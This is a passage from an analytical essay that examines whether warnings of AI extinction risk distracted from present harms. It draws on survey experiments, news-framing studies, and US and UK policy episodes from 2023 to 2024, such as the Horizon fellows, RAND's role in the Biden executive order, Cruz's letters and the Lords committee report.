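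### Three survey experiments

The best direct test of the distraction claim so far concerns ordinary people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants from the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

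Each participant in a treatment group saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, a second only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

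The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests they ran.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28* (1–5 scale) | – | +0.25* (1–5); +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | +0.18* (1–5) | – | +0.12 (1–5); +0.14 (1–10) |
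| Likelihood of immediate risks | – | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate risks | – | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Only one result suggested that they also distracted people from immediate risks. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That result narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and the larger third study found a small effect in the opposite direction. Hoes and Gilardi therefore conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, a slightly more cautious claim than their title makes.

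Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and considered the immediate harms more likely. Any distraction would have had to overcome participants' strong existing preference for the critics' own priorities.

The experiments have two important limits. Participants read five headlines once, which is much less exposure than months of coverage. They also rated each risk separately, so someone could give both nine out of ten. The ratings therefore show whether one worry weakens another, but not which risk people would put first if they could deal with only one.

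### Why institutions may behave differently

Legislators face that choice regularly. Suppose a committee has ten days a year for hearings on AI, and its members worry equally about catastrophe and biased hiring software. If they spend six days on catastrophe, only four remain for everything else, even though nobody has become less concerned about hiring. But if alarm about catastrophe persuades the chair to add six days, the other subjects lose no time. A survey of the members' concerns would give the same result in both cases.

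The same goes for budgets, and the effect on expertise may last longer. A government that sets up a new AI body in a month of headlines about extinction will probably hire people who study extinction risk, and they will keep choosing the research questions after the headlines have changed. Kak worried that the letters would have this effect, which experiments on newspaper readers could not confirm or rule out.

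In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that institutions were distracted. Most of the team worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They say that Britain's summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, in which the leading industrial democracies discussed rules for advanced AI, prioritised speculative catastrophes and a narrow technical idea of safety. They call the result a "visibility gap" between real consequences and hypothetical ones.

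To show what the officials were missing, they reviewed 167 papers on the harms and risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. They sorted these harms and risks into 14 categories, covering effects on individuals, society and the natural environment. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination, and others with unreliable performance or misinformation.

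The review is good evidence that officials had a large literature on present harms available to them, but much weaker evidence about what they did with it, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues coded academic papers and not agendas, guest lists or spending. Even a proven gap between the literature and the government's priorities would not show that talk of extinction had caused it, since a government might prefer a technical idea of safety because it wants to attract AI companies and avoid a fight over labour or copyright. Still, Swoboda and colleagues, who reject the distraction argument, concede a similar description of the summit. The two sides disagree less about what the summit emphasised than about whether that emphasis hindered efforts to address present harms.

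### What the news covered

The critics also blamed the press, and researchers have measured its coverage of AI. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They used a program to label the sentences about AI with "semantic frames", which are types of situation such as a warning or a risk.

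Danger-related frames rose from 1.76% of all frames before the launch to 2.19% after it, and the share of articles with at least one rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The sites also published far more about AI, 842 articles a month compared with 132 before the launch. These figures imply that articles with a danger frame rose from about 50 a month to about 380, mainly because there was more news about AI.

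A danger frame can also describe AI as protection against a danger, so two people coded 400 of the sentences by hand. The first saw AI as the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences from before the launch and 64% of those from after it. The second saw it as the source in 31% and 67.5%. Part of the increase came from vague threats, whose share roughly doubled. Much of the rest concerned fraud and abuse, which are present harms, so the coverage became more alarmed but did not necessarily focus more on extinction.

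The data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so they don't cover that summer, when the dispute peaked. They also exclude paywalled newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

A later study covers a longer period and separates existential risk from other dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to find and classify the negative effects of AI reported in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported such effects, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination, and 7.24% covered existential risks. The share covering existential risks was 9.1% in right-leaning outlets and 6.8%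 in left-leaning ones, too small a difference to suggest that the subject belonged to one political side.

The figures are approximate, because the model scored only 0.60 for agreement with human coders, where 1 is perfect, even though the researchers dropped the categories it handled worst. An average over almost three years could also hide a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction dominated. Still, 7% would be surprisingly low if coverage of catastrophe had crowded out present harms over the whole period. The study also does not weight articles by prominence, and a front-page story may influence officials more than twenty short items further back.

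*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study with a better-performing classifier, compared 12,385 articles from six countries using a standard list of seven kinds of risk. The table lists four of these risks and the percentage of each country's articles that covered each one. An article could cover more than one.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
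|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

British and American readers thus saw much the same coverage, except that malicious use got more attention in Britain. A fifth category, failures and limitations of AI systems, appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. It includes dangerous capabilities and loss of control as well as ordinary unreliability.

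The American outlets differed more by politics. Discrimination and toxicity, which concern scholars of present harms, featured in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% from left-leaning ones, but the two groups covered different kinds of bias. The right-leaning articles were often about bias against conservatives, or about Gemini's pictures of the American founders as people of colour. The left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. In coverage of AI system failures, right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, and left-leaning outlets on chatbots with weak safeguards. Two legislators could therefore want different laws even if both called AI bias a priority and found support for that in the news they read.

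None of the three content studies measures coverage of effective altruism, longtermism or the origins critique. Their categories cover dangers, but not the people who warn about them or those who question the warnings. The studies therefore can't show how often readers came across the critique, or whether it became more common before officials began to repeat it. A monthly count of articles that mention both AI and effective altruism would be a start, but someone would also need to read enough of them to separate criticism of the movement from news about Sam Bankman-Fried's trial.

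## Washington, 2023–2024: funded fellows, Senate hearings and the Biden order

Senators began questioning AI executives in May 2023, five months before *Politico* asked who was paying some of the Senate's AI advisers. The early hearings show what worried senators before that story appeared. On 16 May Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on technology, played a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written for him about disinformation and discrimination. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he then listed housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud and deepfakes, and called the loss of millions of jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare".

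Testifying to Congress in spring 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where people had most to lose, and none for the technology itself. Altman expected jobs to get better, but when asked for his own worst fear, he said that AI might "cause significant harm to the world". Within days, Olson (2023) applied the origins critique to this answer in a Bloomberg column, *Don’t Go Down That AI Longtermism Rabbit Hole*, which connected it with Silicon Valley's longtermism.

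By the 25 July hearing, Blumenthal had added extinction to his list of AI's dangers. His witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he praised their "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers and proposed an agency that would develop countermeasures against AI systems that escape control. He still raised his earlier concerns, saying that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs".

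Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities. He described a world in which two or three corporations control AI as a dystopia. He entered a newspaper article into the record about the toll on the workers who filter ChatGPT's content, one of the harms that Gebru and her co-authors had accused the pause letter of ignoring. Amy Klobuchar spoke about faked election advertisements. Even Amodei put bias, privacy and misinformation first in his written list of risks, although he spent his few minutes of speaking time on biological weapons.

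Opening statements show what senators meant to stress, which may differ from what persuaded them later in the day. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed surprise at how much of the July session dealt with existential risk. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, began its summary with his question about "immediate threats" to elections. His list of worries had grown, which counts against the idea that a politician can worry about only one thing. But all three witnesses were known for warning about catastrophe, which fits Amba Kak's complaint about who gets treated as an expert.

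### Who paid the fellows

On 13 October *Politico* published an article about these senators' staff, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022, with nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets outside organisations cover such salaries.

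The fellows were well placed to influence AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was preparing a bill with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each of those three colleagues had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing plan with Hawley, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also had ties to the AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's officers sat on Anthropic's board.

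The critics Bordelon quoted made all four of the claims that usually appear together, about ideology, money, distraction and capture. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network's preoccupation with speculative harms would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction". In support of the distraction claim, he said Congress pays attention to technology so briefly that people who want a law feel they "get one shot".

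Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has an interest, whatever the funder believes.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not test applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. He also said rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden rich companies but spare start-ups. Zwetsloot gave more detail in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows, one of whom had helped run the government's free Covid test programme, took about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, and then talked to possible hosts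 until both sides agreed on a match. Most earned $105,000 a year. Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policies.

Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with these replies. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, which Bordelon found, said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Zwetsloot described Open Philanthropy as one funder among several. Yet Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation. The *Examiner* also counted nine fellows in Republican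 congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and a source close to the institute told it that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism.

A funder can influence policy without screening anyone for belief or giving orders. If it pays for training in a field that attracts people worried about catastrophe, more such people will reach Congress, and some will stay. Bordelon established that the fellows had access to Senate offices, but he did not identify a clause in a bill that a fellow had written against a senator's wishes. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow worked on licensing, and Young's said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Fortune (2023), summarising the article a few days later, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". This was too strong, since Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

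In December, Bordelon (2023) complicated his earlier story by reporting, in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six more AI fellows in the Senate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) ran the programme. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and then asked friends at the companies for money. The five companies provided about 35% of the budget, and Horizon added $150,000. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked.

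Heinrich and Rounds now had fellows from both programmes. Anyone who objected to Horizon because a donor with an interest in AI rules was paying congressional staff had, to be consistent, to object at least as strongly to this programme, whose backers would have to obey those rules. Together, the two articles make a good case for disclosure and for a larger congressional payroll. Several people on Capitol Hill told Bordelon that fellows were filling a gap left by budget cuts and the 1995 closure of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The articles give weaker support to the idea that effective altruism was a unique intrusion into an otherwise independent legislature.

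### Schumer's forums

Schumer also held nine closed meetings with outside experts, called the AI Insight Forums. He and his three colleagues, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, said that more than 150 experts attended in total and that the group had sought out trade unions and civil rights leaders as well as companies. Raji attended the first forum. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended in October, according to his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023).

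Schumer devoted the eighth forum, on 6 December, to long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". The day before, Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) reported often hearing the distraction argument, along with the suspicion that the biggest companies were using fear to protect themselves. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Axios that so many people believed in "God-like AI" that policymakers felt they had to act. She did not want "dogmatic narratives" to drown out good-faith work on possible risks. Calling a view dogmatic comes close to an origins critique, but Omaar criticised how its supporters argued and did not mention which movement they came from.

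Her written evidence was similar. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) told the senators that most doomsday scenarios depend on someone building a godlike machine, and that claims about developers playing God are misleading. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023), a prominent AI researcher and investor, complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Neither he nor Omaar was asking for the rules that Raji wanted. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Schumer's office, also lists among the guests the head of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Janet Haven of Data & Society, which studies technology's social effects.

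In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) concluded that AI left unchecked poses "both immediate and long-term risks". He did not say which to address first, which let him keep all sides involved. Afterwards he told reporters that the panel had taken a calmer approach than many of the experts who speak publicly about such dangers, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

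### RAND, the executive order and the standards agency

The people the critics complained about had more visible success with RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government for decades. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Also in April, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott, whom Bordelon described as a well-known effective altruist, emailed contacts a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the internet. RAND said the plan wasn't final. Alstott testified about existential risk that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

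President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Its fourth section required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models, "dual-use foundation models", to report their training and safety tests to the government. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The section also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to write safety standards for AI.

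Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due the following week, the *Examiner* later reported. According to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Bordelon reported in mid-December that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the order's fourth section. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order adopted all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress.

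RAND's influence on the order is the best documented in the whole episode, and it came from the people under criticism. But it was limited. Alstott's April plan called for licences, while the order required only reports. In July, seven leading companies had already promised the White House that they would do more security testing and be more open, so some duty to share results might well have followed without RAND.

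The next dispute was about money. On 14 December the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up to test advanced models. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), published by Representative Foushee's office, lists six signatories, three from each party, and its headline refers to diligence in "AI Safety Research Funding". NIST was planning research grants, potentially including one to RAND. According to *Politico*, as quoted in VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, the committee leaders criticised the agency for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competition.

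The letter went out the day before Bordelon's article on RAND and the executive order, so that article cannot have prompted it. His October article, which reported Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, could have prompted it. Another plausible motive was to protect NIST's role, which Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, had been defending for some time. Before NIST released its AI risk framework in January 2023, he had complained that a White House initiative conflicted with it, as Inside Cybersecurity's *House GOP committee leaders press White House on potential policy conflicts* reported. An open competition for grants was also a modest request that both people who fear catastrophe and people who study discrimination could support.

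In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, to the AI Safety Institute. They feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. In the same article, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists said he understood why scientists would be apprehensive about measuring hypothetical risks. He also called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work the executive order had assigned, such as testing whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

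The government appointed Christiano despite the objection. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists him as head of AI safety in the team that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced on 16 April. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* overstated his position, because the institute already had a director, Elizabeth Kelly. Officials defended their choices as the best people in their fields. The objection was the most direct use of the origins critique in Washington in these two years, because opponents cited ideological origins as a reason to keep a named person out of a job.

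### Cruz's letters

That summer Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies asking who was paying the temporary staff who carried out Biden's order, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. In his 1 July letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he wrote that critics had raised "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were serving their funders instead of the American people, and cited Bordelon's article of 13 October in a footnote. He also called Moskovitz "a leader of the 'Effective Altruism' movement", citing the *New York Post*.

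Cruz's letter meets the first of the four checks, since it shows that an elected official had read the reporting, used it in an official letter and named the movement. He accepted the critics' account of who was influencing policy and found their concerns reasonable. But those critics included Raji and Venkatasubramanian, who wanted the government to act on biased algorithms. Cruz rejected that policy in the same letter, dismissing "algorithmic discrimination" as "an alarmist phrase" meant to justify policing and possibly censoring software.

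Cruz's request for names was better founded than his description of the money. He concluded that large technology companies were shaping policy "from the inside" through these salaries, but in one prominent case the arrangement was less simple. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes documents about Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny brought into the Biden White House from a Georgetown University centre that depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan, who helped to design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, told the *Examiner* that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire experts.

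In September Cruz wrote to RAND, mentioning that one of its part-time scientists advocated effective altruism. But most of the letter accused RAND and the administration of seeking to censor Americans, and he referred to NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards". By November he had dropped effective altruism from his argument. On the 21st he asked the attorney general, Merrick Garland, whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. The centre was hosting a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute on how companies should handle severe risks from their most advanced models.

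In the Senate Commerce Committee text (2024), Cruz wrote that the centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy". He cited its website, which counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He did not mention effective altruism or longtermism. Scholars of present harms would have been surprised by the description, since a conference on severe risks from frontier models was close to what they had been complaining about for two years. The distinction between the two research communities hardly mattered to Cruz, because both gave reasons to regulate American companies.

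Cruz's legal argument had a gap. The law he quoted covers people who act in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal. He showed that the centre was British, had lobbied officials and had worked with a British government institute, but not that the British government directed or financed it. The centre said that it was aware of his request. Cruz was still in the minority party when he wrote to Garland, who had two months left in office. The Senate Commerce Committee publicised the letter in *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

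### Which risks came first

Present harms were on the White House's agenda before anyone in Washington was complaining about effective altruists. In March 2022, *Politico* described the White House science office as pursuing an "aggressive agenda" on algorithmic discrimination, in a passage Cruz later quoted. That same year, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Venkatasubramanian co-wrote. By October 2023, he and his allies were trying to defend the place they had already won for their priorities.

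The executive order came out 17 days after Bordelon's first article, far too soon for the article to have shaped a document with more than 100 instructions to agencies. The order covered both kinds of risk. It warned that irresponsible use of AI "could exacerbate societal harms" and created the reporting duties for advanced models that RAND had helped draft.

Vice President Harris came closer to answering the critics. In London, two days after the order, she asked governments to consider "threats to humanity as a whole, as well as threats to individuals", communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. The next day, at Britain's AI summit, she spoke about "existential threats" and named disinformation as one of the greatest dangers to democracy. Cruz quoted both remarks in his letter to RAND as signs of a plan for censorship. A scholar of present harms would have seen her as applying the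 language of catastrophe to damage that AI was already doing. She may have taken this idea from the critics, but neither remark names them or the movements they opposed, and the idea also matched what her administration had been doing since early 2022.

Officials kept working on both kinds of risk in 2024. NIST issued guidance on generative AI that covered disinformation and hate speech, and also drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In their May roadmap, the senators asked committees to define artificial general intelligence and to "characterize both the likelihood" of its development and the size of the risks, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). Romney and three colleagues published a framework on extreme risks, such as AI that helps terrorists build weapons. Wasil and Durgin collected statements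 that acknowledged extreme risks, so their examples cannot show how common such statements were. They do show that some senators were still addressing these risks after seven months of bad publicity about the people who supported work on them.

Where concern about catastrophe did weaken, lobbying is a more likely cause than the critiques. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose campaign in 2024 led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, and credited it with getting important lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on the technology. None of these lobbyists was asking Congress to address discrimination instead.

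The critique therefore passes the check on trace, because of Cruz's footnote, but does badly on the others. The executive order and the blueprint came too early for the *Politico* series to have shaped them. After the series, the government hired Christiano and senators called for more study of artificial general intelligence, neither of which the scholars wanted. Cruz wanted less regulation of both kinds of risk but had no power to bring it about in 2024.

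After Cruz's party won the presidency, Donald Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. A RAND paper had cautioned in April 2024 that the order "could be overturned by a new president". Cruz's November letter had complained about burdens on innovation, censorship and competition with China without mentioning effective altruism, and those complaints were enough reason for a Republican to want the order revoked.

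## Britain and the AI summits, 2023–2026

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation approach" to AI and left existing regulators to apply five general principles. Eight months later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched an AI Safety Institute. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) traces the steps in between. In April ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage the use of safe models. In June Sunak announced the summit, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and its original job of spreading AI through public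 services was left to other officials.

That summer the government also disbanded two advisory bodies with broader remits, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, while the taskforce gained a board of experts in AI research and national security. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that the government had needed to be more agile and was still interested in responsible innovation. Whatever the motive, the changes removed a formal route to ministers for people who advised on AI's wider effects on society, at the same time as they created one for specialists in frontier risk. Amba Kak had worried about this lasting effect on expertise.

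### Who persuaded Sunak

Laurie Clarke of *Politico*'s European edition looked to the people around the prime minister to explain his AI plans. Her article, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, came out on 14 September 2023, a month before Bordelon's on Washington, and made a similar case. Three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations had funding from donors linked to EA. Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit for Sunak, had urged people at an EA conference in June to consider jobs or secondments in government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, had presented Sunak's advisers with a paper on regulating the most powerful models, and its head of AI policy was about to start working one day a week in the technology department.

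Like Bordelon, Clarke established that these people had access. The government disputed that effective altruism had influenced its policy. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, told her that groups like his had lobbied ministers for years. He wasn't sure they had got better at it, but he thought the world had got worse.

ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as panicking when Sunak announced the summit, eight days after the extinction statement. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. ChatGPT and the scientists' warnings explain better than the EA network why Sunak wanted advice on the subject, but the network helps explain who was available to give it.

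By December the acronym TESCREAL had reached British opinion writing. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) credited it to the scholars Torres and Gebru and said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". Spiked, a magazine with libertarian sympathies, was borrowing the term from two people who wanted much stricter regulation.

### The summit and the letter against it

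More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners criticised the summit in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, two days before it opened. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data coordinated the letter. The signatories wrote that "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit", as Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) reports. They accused the government of letting a few corporations shape the rules and of concentrating on speculative risks. British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI not just tech bros* also quotes their complaint that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". None of these objections depended on a critique of the philosophy behind AI risk concern.

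In Amnesty International UK's *Sunak’s AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact*, Damini Satija pointed out that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to catch benefit cheats, ignoring research showing that such systems discriminate. The summit could have discussed that risk using evidence from systems already in use.

Milligan and Deutsch's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (2023) reported that Sunak was pressing governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". According to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, the summit produced three main results for him: a declaration on tackling the biggest threats, a deal to vet companies' models before release, and an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change.

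The Bletchley Declaration listed bias, privacy and human rights among the issues governments needed to address. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* later reported that Sunak had also given the new institute a wide remit, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The declaration and the remit therefore covered the critics' subjects, but the practical commitments concerned frontier models, and the declaration gave workers and affected communities no role in carrying them out.

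### The Lords committee

The Lords committee published its report on 2 February 2024, after hearing 41 expert witnesses. It supported the government's overall approach and praised the summit, but found that attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety".

The report shows that the origins critique reached Parliament, though it plays only a small part in the text. The committee mentions critics who think the focus on catastrophe distracts from copyright infringement, bias and reliability, and cites Clarke's article in a footnote. It cites the article again as an example of public interest in Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies. After questioning him and corresponding with the department, the committee saw no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the change in policy.

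The committee used Clarke's reporting without taking up her argument about ideology. It did not discuss effective altruism or longtermism as movements when it covered capture and risk, and it even cited a post on the Effective Altruism Forum when describing how future hacking tools might develop. Neither Gebru nor Torres appears on its list of witnesses. Gebru's earlier research had more influence, since the committee cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" twice when discussing discrimination and other harms to society.

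Some of the strongest complaints about talk of catastrophe came from business. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that "speculative claims of AI risk" could help large companies establish a "government-protected cartel". The committee cited the firm and a lawyer from Clifford Chance when it reported that concern about existential risk was distracting from more immediate risks. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, also saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", and the Southampton computer scientist Wendy Hall said the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied that the government's work was still balanced even though the rhetoric had changed.

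The committee distinguished catastrophic risk from existential risk, though many critics treat the two as one. It took its threshold for a catastrophe from the government's National Risk Register.

| Risk | Committee's judgement | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation | The most immediate security risks, with minor to moderate impact | Faster expansion of existing defences |
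| Discrimination and other harm to society | Language models are particularly prone to bias | New techniques from the AI Safety Institute, and a place in the government's risk register |
| Catastrophe, with more than 1,000 British deaths | Unlikely within three years, but possible | An immediate study of how it could happen and of warning signs |
| Existential risk | Almost certainly not within three years, and very probably not within ten | Monitoring that does not distract from nearer risks |

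The inquiry had set out to look only three years ahead, which favoured nearer risks. The ten-year judgement had weaker support. Phil Blunsom of the AI company Cohere saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell told the committee that the models still lacked important abilities, such as carrying out long-term plans, but that he couldn't say with certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to develop them.

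Scholars who study AI's present harms could welcome the call to include ethicists and social scientists among the institute's advisers. But the committee gave at least as much weight to commercial opportunity, and it wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. People who fear an AI catastrophe had also been asking for such tests.

### The government's reply

Ministers at first did "not accept" the findings, as the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, later reminded them. In a more accommodating formal reply in April, the technology secretary, Donelan (2024), wrote that a new risk register would cover both catastrophic and immediate risks, including bias. She added that the institute would examine misuse, loss of control and harm to society, and was already working with ethicists. This was close to what the committee had asked for, but some of it predated the report, since an official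 had already told the inquiry that the institute would study societal harms and consult ethicists.

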